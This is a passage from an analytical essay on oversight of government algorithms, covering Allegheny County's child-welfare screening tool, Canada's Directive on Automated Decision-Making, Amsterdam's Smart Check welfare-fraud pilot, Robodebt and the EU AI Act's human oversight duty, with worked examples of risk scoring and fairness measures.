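A medical-device company would have needed the FDA to agree to changes this large, either in advance or when it made them. The county could act faster, but it evaluated its own work.

The county had outsiders review the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes an ethical review before the launch by Tim Dare, a philosopher, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies. They concluded that the tool was ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives, and that not using the most accurate method would raise its own ethical problems. A 2018 evaluation examined how the county had introduced the tool. A 2019 Stanford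 evaluation of its effects suggested that decisions had become more accurate, especially for White children, but the 17 months of follow-up were too short to establish much.

The county published these reports, disclosed the technical fault, and gave its data to researchers who later criticised it. Few agencies are as open. Outsiders could therefore find problems, but they had no power to make the county fix them. The county could have given an evaluation more force by stating beforehand which results would suspend the default.

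The department could have stopped the tool most easily. Oregon's child-welfare agency dropped a similar tool after concerns about its effect on Black families, and Amsterdam's city government ended a trial of its own welfare-fraud model. The county's chief executive could presumably have ordered a halt too, but in 2018 his office defended the tool. Eubanks (2018), who wrote the book *Automating Inequality*, says in a reply that the office had published a statement calling key parts of her criticism inaccurate.

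Families had a weaker position, since many did not know that the score existed and they had no clear way to contest it. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that a lawyer filed a disability discrimination complaint with the Justice Department for one family, and filed or helped with similar claims for two others. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that federal lawyers were examining the tool. In July 2026 an advocacy newsletter, PMC Intelligence Desk's *The Number That Knocks*, reported that the inquiry had still produced no public findings and that the federal government was offering $6 million to child-welfare agencies to try predictive tools.

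## Canada's rules for automated government decisions

In Allegheny County, one department ran the screening tool and also decided when to change it. In Canada's federal government, each department runs its own systems, but the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government administration, sets the rules for them. The board's staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, drafted the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020.

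The Directive contains all three parts of a hybrid regime. A department must assess its algorithm before using it, a person must make the final decision in the most serious cases, and the Secretariat must review the rules on a schedule. The Directive is a government policy that departments must follow, but it lacks the legal force of an act of Parliament.

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive applies to any technology, not just AI, that makes or helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The output can be a summary of a file, a fraud score, a recommendation or the final decision. The Directive covers software that filters job applicants, as well as pilot projects whose results affect real people. It does not cover a program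 that only applies an age limit written into a regulation, because that takes no judgment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the definition may also cover AI agents.

### From answers to a score

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers fit the system it actually built. It then publishes the second version. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as it stood in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk:

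| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, effects on disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its output, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, income, how long effects last and whether anyone can reverse them |
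| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, accuracy |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages those risks. Their topics are consultation, data quality, privacy and fair procedure, including whether the system keeps an audit trail and how people can challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) may deduct 15% from its risk score.

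The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is above 75%.

### What each level requires

Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, attaches these requirements to the levels:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
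| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Probably reversible and short-term | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and permanent |
| Notice | None | In plain language | Also published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A person | A person |
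| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board |

Explanations also become more personal as the level rises. For a Level I system, the department publishes a general account of how it reaches common results. At Levels III and IV, it must give its reasons to anyone it refuses a benefit or service. At every level, the department must consult its lawyers, test the data and model for bias, monitor results, and tell people how to challenge a decision.

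The line between Levels II and III matters most, because below it a system may refuse someone without any person looking at the case. In fall 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that staff at the two lower levels should at least check the system's quality, receive alerts about undesirable results and be able to override it, which would put them on the loop.

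For decisions above the threshold, the 2023 text requires "specific human intervention points" during the process and a final decision by a human. Officials must complete training courses, but the text does not set a minimum for the time they spend on a case or the evidence they see, or require a test of whether they catch the system's mistakes. A department could therefore comply by having an officer approve recommendations without checking them. Green found the same weakness in other policies on human oversight.

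### A visa system and an insurance system

A hypothetical visa system shows how much the score can matter. Suppose that the immigration department wants a model to sort applications and refuse the weakest ones. The risk questions give it 92 points, and its safeguards earn 63 of the 77 mitigation points. The calculation is

before the deduction: 92 / 169 = 54%, which is Level III

after the deduction: (0.85 × 92) / 169 = 46%, which is Level II.

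The deduction removes the requirements for a person to make the final decision and for the top official to give approval. The applicants are the same, and a wrong refusal would hurt them just as much. The deduction can have this effect for any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99.

One argument for the deduction is that it gives departments more reason to build audit trails and workable appeals, which do protect people. But these safeguards protect people in different ways from a human decision. An appeal helps only those who use it, and many foreign applicants may not know how. A department could also reach 62 points without consulting anyone, because the other safeguards are worth up to 67.

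Another problem is that the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. If officials could not answer risk questions worth 8 of the visa system's points, its score would fall to 84, which would put it at Level II even without the deduction. Scoring unknown risks at the maximum would give departments a reason to find the answers.

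The weights also give data questions slightly more points than all the questions about effects on people combined. The worst possible answers on both the decision and its impact would add up to 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system that could do severe and permanent harm would stay at Level II if it scored fewer than 25 of the 109 points available elsewhere, perhaps because it used simple rules and little personal data. A rule that automatically placed any system with irreversible effects at Level III would prevent this.

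The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system for managing work on Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. The system scored 30 for risk, which would be 18% on the 2026 scale. Its mitigation score of 29 was too low to reduce the risk score. It was rated Level I, the lowest level, so the department did not have to get a peer review or notify claimants.

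The new process gives priority to active claims. If a claimant asks about their file, an officer recalculates the claim, and a separate branch reviews certain contentious issues. The right to a recalculation is a sensible safeguard for a low-risk system, but it depends on the claimant asking, and people have less reason to ask if they aren't told that software is sorting the work. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed requiring notice at Level I as well.

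### Systems outside the Directive

The Directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The most important federal institution it doesn't cover is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own governing law. The Directive therefore wouldn't apply if Canada's tax agency ran a scheme like HMRC's check of Child Benefit records against travel data. It also doesn't cover provincial governments or the armed forces, though it does cover the Department of National Defence.

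The rules have another gap, because they exempt any system that a department built or bought before April 2020 until the department significantly changes it. Giving the system new analytical abilities or using it on a different group of people counts as a significant change. Ordinary maintenance does not count, nor does retraining that leaves the system's functions largely the same. But retraining can change which people a model flags, as it can with medical devices, so an old fraud model could change several times without anyone having to assess it.

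National security systems are also exempt. The Secretariat advises departments to comply anyway wherever this would not harm national security, and says that in some cases they can complete and publish an assessment. The public has little way to tell which departments follow this advice.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) listed agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, as exempt from the directive. Later that year, the Secretariat proposed ending the exemption, and the 2025 edition of the guide no longer mentions it.

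Departments that fall under the Directive can ask a central technology board for an exception. They have to name the requirement they cannot meet and explain why, and a senior official must approve the request first.

### Four reviews

The Secretariat has reviewed the Directive four times. The first review led to amendments in April 2021 that clarified the rules and strengthened those on transparency and quality. The second, in 2021–22, produced guidelines for interpreting the requirements.

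Officials consulted more than 30 groups in 2022 for the third review of the Directive, including universities, unions and the Canadian Human Rights Commission, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* set out the staff's case for testing models for bias, applying the Directive to the government's internal services and reviewing it every two years. The April 2023 amendments extended the Directive to decisions about the government's own employees and required departments to publish their assessments and peer review findings before launching a system.

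For the fourth review, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes a search of the literature and a comparison with the laws of other countries. The Secretariat then invited comments until January 2025. Its main proposals were these:

- A senior official would approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the rules.
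- The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of those summaries.
- Departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct problems.
- Experts would review the impact assessment as well as the system, and a journal article describing the system would no longer count as peer review.

Some proposals would have loosened the rules. For example, the Secretariat wanted to drop the duty to release source code because the duty applied to no other government software. It also sought views on banning certain uses, such as police action against someone solely because an algorithm predicts that they will commit a crime.

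The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. It cites greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring as the main improvements. Departments must now approve every update to an assessment, as the Secretariat had proposed. The questionnaire has grown from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in 2024 to 65 and 41. Both *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on AI risk management in Canada, and The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* give 24 June 2026, which has passed, as the deadline for existing systems to comply with the amended rules.

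Canada does well on commitment by the standard that McCray, Oye and Petersen applied to American regulators. The Secretariat promised regular reviews and carried them out, and three of the four led to changes in the text. The evidence behind the changes is weaker. Consultation can reveal that a rule is unclear or that officials have overlooked a group of people, and it probably contributed to the questions about disability. But it cannot show how often a system wrongly refuses someone, or whether peer review finds faults that the department missed.

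### Whether departments follow the rules

By August 2024, more than four years after new systems had to comply with the Directive, departments had published 22 assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that interviewed Treasury Board officials. That is fewer than one assessment for every four institutions the Directive covers.

The seemingly low number is not a compliance rate, because some institutions may have no system that needs an assessment and others may rely on systems from before 2020. The government also publishes an AI Register, which *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines. Dividing the number of assessments by the number of Register entries would be misleading, because many AI tools have nothing to do with administrative decisions and many systems under the Directive do not use AI. Calculating a true rate would require a list of every system that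 makes or supports administrative decisions, including those that departments wrongly believe to be exempt.

The Secretariat's own proposals suggest that it lacked this information. In 2024 it said its goal was to "increase and verify" compliance, and it probably would not have needed signed summaries from departments if it already had a reliable way to check.

The World Privacy Forum points out that the Canadian process, like similar tools in Dubai and Ghana, relies on self-assessment. The people who answer the questions usually want the project to go ahead, and a lower score means less work for them. As safeguards, departments must be ready to produce evidence for their answers, the public can read the results, and outside experts review systems at Level II and above.

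Each of these helps, but a department that underestimates its system's risks may rate it Level I and so avoid the peer review that could have exposed the mistake. Departments also choose their own reviewers, who can include a contractor they pay. The Secretariat could provide a better check by picking some Level I and II assessments at random each year and having someone else answer the questions again. If the second score was often higher, the government would know that departments were widely underestimating risks.

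The 2023 text lets the Treasury Board take any measure that federal financial law allows to penalize a department that breaks the rules. But only Level IV systems need the board's approval before they start, so the board may learn of a violation by a lower-level system long after that system has begun to affect people.

### Whether decisions improved

Even full compliance would not show whether people get better decisions. A published assessment and a peer review show that officials completed a form and an expert examined the system, but neither measures how many eligible people the department refused before and after it introduced the software.

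The Directive requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are. That could supply the missing evidence, but around the end of 2024, more than five years after the Directive took effect, the Secretariat still listed its guidance on this duty as upcoming. Without a common method, one department could report shorter waiting times and another the number of files processed, and both figures could improve while wrong refusals became more common.

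The records of complaints and overrides that the fourth review proposed would be more informative, but they would still miss mistakes that the officer accepted and the applicant never challenged. To find those, a department could process some cases without the system's help, as Dane County did with its bail scores. Specialists could then decide a sample of cases again, including some processed with the system and some without it.

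Getting enough cases is less of an obstacle for a large federal programme than for a county court. Suppose officials make the wrong decision in 5% of cases without the system and 4% with it. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 6,700 cases in each group. A busy visa or benefits programme could collect that many fairly quickly, although having specialists decide more than 13,000 cases again would be expensive.

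## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city did much of what Canada's Directive requires of federal departments, and then ran a live test whose results could end the project. It began designing the model in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

Dutch officials had reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

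Amsterdam was unusually open about its model. When the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city handed them over at once. Lighthouse investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures, and officials could not exactly reproduce some of their earlier results.

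### How the model chose applications

A caseworker in Amsterdam checks each new welfare application and can send a suspicious one to the enforcement department. Investigators there may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home, and the applicant may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review). The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the caseworker's first selection, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

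The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the score. It used 15 facts, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement.

People made all the decisions after the model flagged an application. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, describes three steps. An enforcement employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a colleague investigated it if so, and someone in the income department decided whether to pay. Income staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to counter automation bias. Nobody could lose a benefit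 because of the score alone, but being investigated can be harmful, as it can in child protection.

### Advice for and against

Before the pilot, the city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights and consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. All three approved the project.

The Participation Council did not. This was a committee of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and advocates, that advised the city on welfare policy. Officials presented the model to it in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised them to stop, for reasons that openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises:

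- The model treated characteristics such as age as signs of possible fraud, which the council considered discriminatory.
- Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

In response to the first objection, officials removed age and some other variables. They took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, but did not accept that the small number of frauds made the project disproportionate. The elected city council had little chance to discuss the third point because it first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

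### Four measures of fairness

To test for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. A false positive here is an applicant whom the model flagged although the application did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calculated four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Definition | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
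|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken.

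The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, since staff need to investigate only the applications that the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications were sound.

But an equal false positive share can still leave honest people with unequal risks. The measures are related by

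false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that needs no investigation.

The table implies that about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had brought the false positive share to 14% for both groups, an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged (0.14 / 0.53) and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 35% chance (0.14 / 0.40). When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, equalizing one measure usually leaves others unequal. The difference in error rates may also be partly false, because it depends on the judgment of investigators who could have been harder on foreigners.

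### Correcting the bias on past data

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

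Officials also tested the caseworkers' own selections for bias, which few agencies do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model, more often wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose that 60% of non-Western applicants in the data and 50% of an equally large Western group needed investigating, or 55% overall. The non-Western cases that needed investigating would get a weight of 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92, and the Western ones 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.10. The cases that needed no investigation would get weights of 1.125 for non-Western applicants and 0.90 for Western ones. Both groups would then appear to need investigation 55% of the time, and the model would be less likely to treat facts that correlate with nationality as warning signs.

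On past applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew considerably, as did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to a smaller group, such as migrant women.

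### What the live pilot found

The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city would judge the model on whether it was free of bias and whether it selected applications better than caseworkers did.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations, but that each was about as likely to find something as under the caseworkers' old process.

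The extra investigations have a likely explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, but caseworkers normally selected only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on the first population will overestimate risk in the second. If half of the training cases needed investigating and only 7% of live applications did, the evidence behind a score of 0.56 would imply a real probability of about 9%:

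odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096, or a probability of about 9%.

Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this part of the problem. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women (a relative difference of 22%), it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated both groups alike. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take around 6,400 applications, four times as many as the pilot covered.

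openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account than the journalists do. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The small numbers make "inconclusive" a fair description of the bias results, but the two accounts of the model's performance cannot both be right.

The design of the pilot makes this dispute hard to settle. According to Lighthouse, the model replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city had to compare the model's results with those from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. MIT Technology Review, however, reported that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers and half to the model, as Dane County did with its bail scores, it could have compared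 the two directly.

### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and his staff could not say with certainty that it didn't. He later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have supplied many of the missing applications. In April 2024 the council agreed to stop.

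No pilot could have made it certain that the model would not discriminate, and the caseworkers had already failed to meet that condition. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because it can only really be established after it has happened. The researchers in the Swedish screening trial dealt with a similar problem by deciding beforehand how much worse a result they would tolerate. Amsterdam could have required, for instance, that no group's false positive share under the model be more than two percentage points above its share under the caseworkers.

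The city knew it had not settled this question. Its audit office had urged the executive to discuss with the elected council how much certainty about bias the city should aim for. The executive agreed in a letter dated 10 October (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023) and promised to start the discussion in the first half of 2024. By then Groot Wassink had made his decision about Smart Check.

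### Whether the project should have begun

One reading is that the process worked. The city tested a tool on a small scale, found that it did not do what officials had promised, and dropped it within months. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The bias tests also revealed something about the caseworkers that nobody had measured before.

On the other reading, the city should have listened in March 2022, when the Participation Council told it to stop. The council had warned that the model might discriminate, but the city spent another 20 months on it and exposed real applicants to needless investigations. De Zwart thinks the city used every recommended safeguard on an idea that was bad from the start. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

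The pilot's results don't show which of these readings is right, because the council's main objection did not depend on accuracy. Even a perfectly fair model would have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of frauds. Whether that is justified is a political question, which the elected council could have answered at a meeting in 2021. Green would require agencies to justify a tool and get approval before adopting it, which would have forced that discussion.

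The case against starting the project is weaker as a defence of what the city does now. Amsterdam has gone back to relying on caseworkers, whose selections its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times when the journalists published in 2025. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, says the council had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

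### Robodebt and the power to stop

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody uses their power to stop a system. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. The government divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If they had claimed benefits in the second half and correctly reported no income, the system could calculate that they owed money. Officers had previously checked such discrepancies, often by contacting employers. Robodebt largely removed that step and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before.

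The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had received warnings from the beginning. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal to cabinet left out this advice. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal and kept issuing debts. An appeal would have led to a public ruling on the whole scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice also found a serious legal problem, and the department never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

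Both governments had evidence against their systems and officials with the authority to end them. In Amsterdam, the evidence came from a test the city had set up to decide whether to continue, and it went to a politician who expected to be criticised for going ahead. In Australia, it went mostly to departments responsible for the scheme, and the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget. Amsterdam's decision was also much easier because its pilot was a few months old and the caseworkers who could replace the model were still in their jobs.

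## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Amsterdam chose its own safeguards for Smart Check. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets common safeguards for all member states. One requires that people be able to oversee any AI system the Act classifies as high-risk.

The human oversight duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. No authority can have punished a breach of the duty, and no court can have ruled on one. The only guides to how it might work are therefore the text of the duty and research on human oversight.

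### How a system becomes high-risk

One way an AI system can be high-risk is under product safety law. This applies if the system is a product that EU safety law covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Under the Omnibus, AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

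An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, public services and law enforcement. A program that ranks job applicants is on the list because of its purpose, regardless of how well it works. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

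The provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, can claim an exception for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support people can still sway them through automation bias, and that it is unclear how anyone would prove it had not. No authority checks the claim before launch, though the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for the exception, which should keep most personal risk scores within the rules. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on where the boundaries lie.

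### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. Amsterdam would have been both for Smart Check, while a bank that buys a credit-scoring program is only a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, covers the provider. It must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it in use, either by building in the necessary measures or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

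- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or supports decisions about them.

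Like the 2023 version of Canada's Directive, neither article sets a minimum time for each case or requires evidence that overseers catch mistakes. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could give its recruiters full authority to override a ranking but only 30 seconds to read each file. A regulator who objected would have to argue that this was not the "necessary support".

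Some good designs may also be hard to reconcile with the text. DWP hides the fraud score from its staff to protect them from automation bias, but staff cannot interpret a score they never see. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allow such a design, though a cautious provider might avoid it.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, can skip this step where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Where the rule applies, the second check adds little if the system has picked out a close lookalike, because both people may make the same mistake.

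### A duty to be aware of automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They argue that the duty concerning this bias is misplaced, or at least incomplete, because it explicitly applies only to the provider. The provider controls the interface and instructions, which can encourage people to rely too much on a system, but the deployer controls other causes, such as heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of accountability. They think courts could read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26, since an overseer who knows nothing about automation bias is hardly competent. This reading is plausible, but no court has considered it.

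Laux and Ruschemeier argue that putting a warning in the manual would not be enough for a provider to comply with Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective. Proving a breach would still be difficult. One bad decision does not establish automation bias, since attentive reviewers also make mistakes, and repeating a deployer's decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for instance, check time stamps to see whether an overseer approved files too quickly to have read them.

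People will also often disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider promises that its hiring tool will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed its target. An overseer might reasonably accept the result, because the gap is only one person and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. An investigator would struggle to tell whether she had used her judgment or deferred to the tool.

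### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran an online experiment with 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

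The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 members of the public did as many sums as they could in five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also played a lending game. Each received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and then decided how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced measured accuracy from about 91% to 84.5% for hiring and from about 92% to 84.5% for lending. It may not have removed all bias, since income can partly stand in for gender.

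That summer, each of the 1,411 professionals chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. The AI showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair one that it would minimise this risk. Participants earned more if they picked someone who did more sums or repaid more money.

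Participants did not follow the AI very often, and the rate was the same for both kinds of AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those with AI earned no more than those without it.

Even this weak influence affected the results. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI participants discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

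The preferences that the professionals had stated beforehand affected their choices equally in all three groups. The fair AI did not reduce this effect, but people also did not use its unbiased grade as a baseline for discriminating more precisely, which Gaudeul and colleagues had worried would happen.

Afterwards, the researchers held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They were happy for AI to analyse data but thought they were better at judging an applicant's individual situation. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

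### What the experiment implies for Article 14

Much of Article 14 relies on informing the overseer. The professionals with the generic AI were explicitly warned that it could make them discriminate, which was the most relevant information they could have had. They still followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. They may have done so because the generic AI better predicted the performance that determined their pay. An employer who cares mainly about results would have the same incentive.

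The article's warning also covers only over-reliance on AI, whereas these participants relied on it too little and partly substituted their own prejudices. Articles 14 and 26 address three of the EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight: the means to intervene, information and the freedom to override. They barely address the fourth, which is whether the overseer's intentions fit the role. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that organisations review overrides for signs of bias. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system but does not require them to monitor the people who override it.

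*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), by European Commission staff at the EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion depends on what oversight is compared with. Professionals who had the generic AI treated women worse than those who had no AI. But the generic AI would almost certainly have treated women worse still if it had decided alone, because the professionals ignored most of its advice. Ignoring it reduced both the effect of the AI's bias and the benefit of its accuracy.

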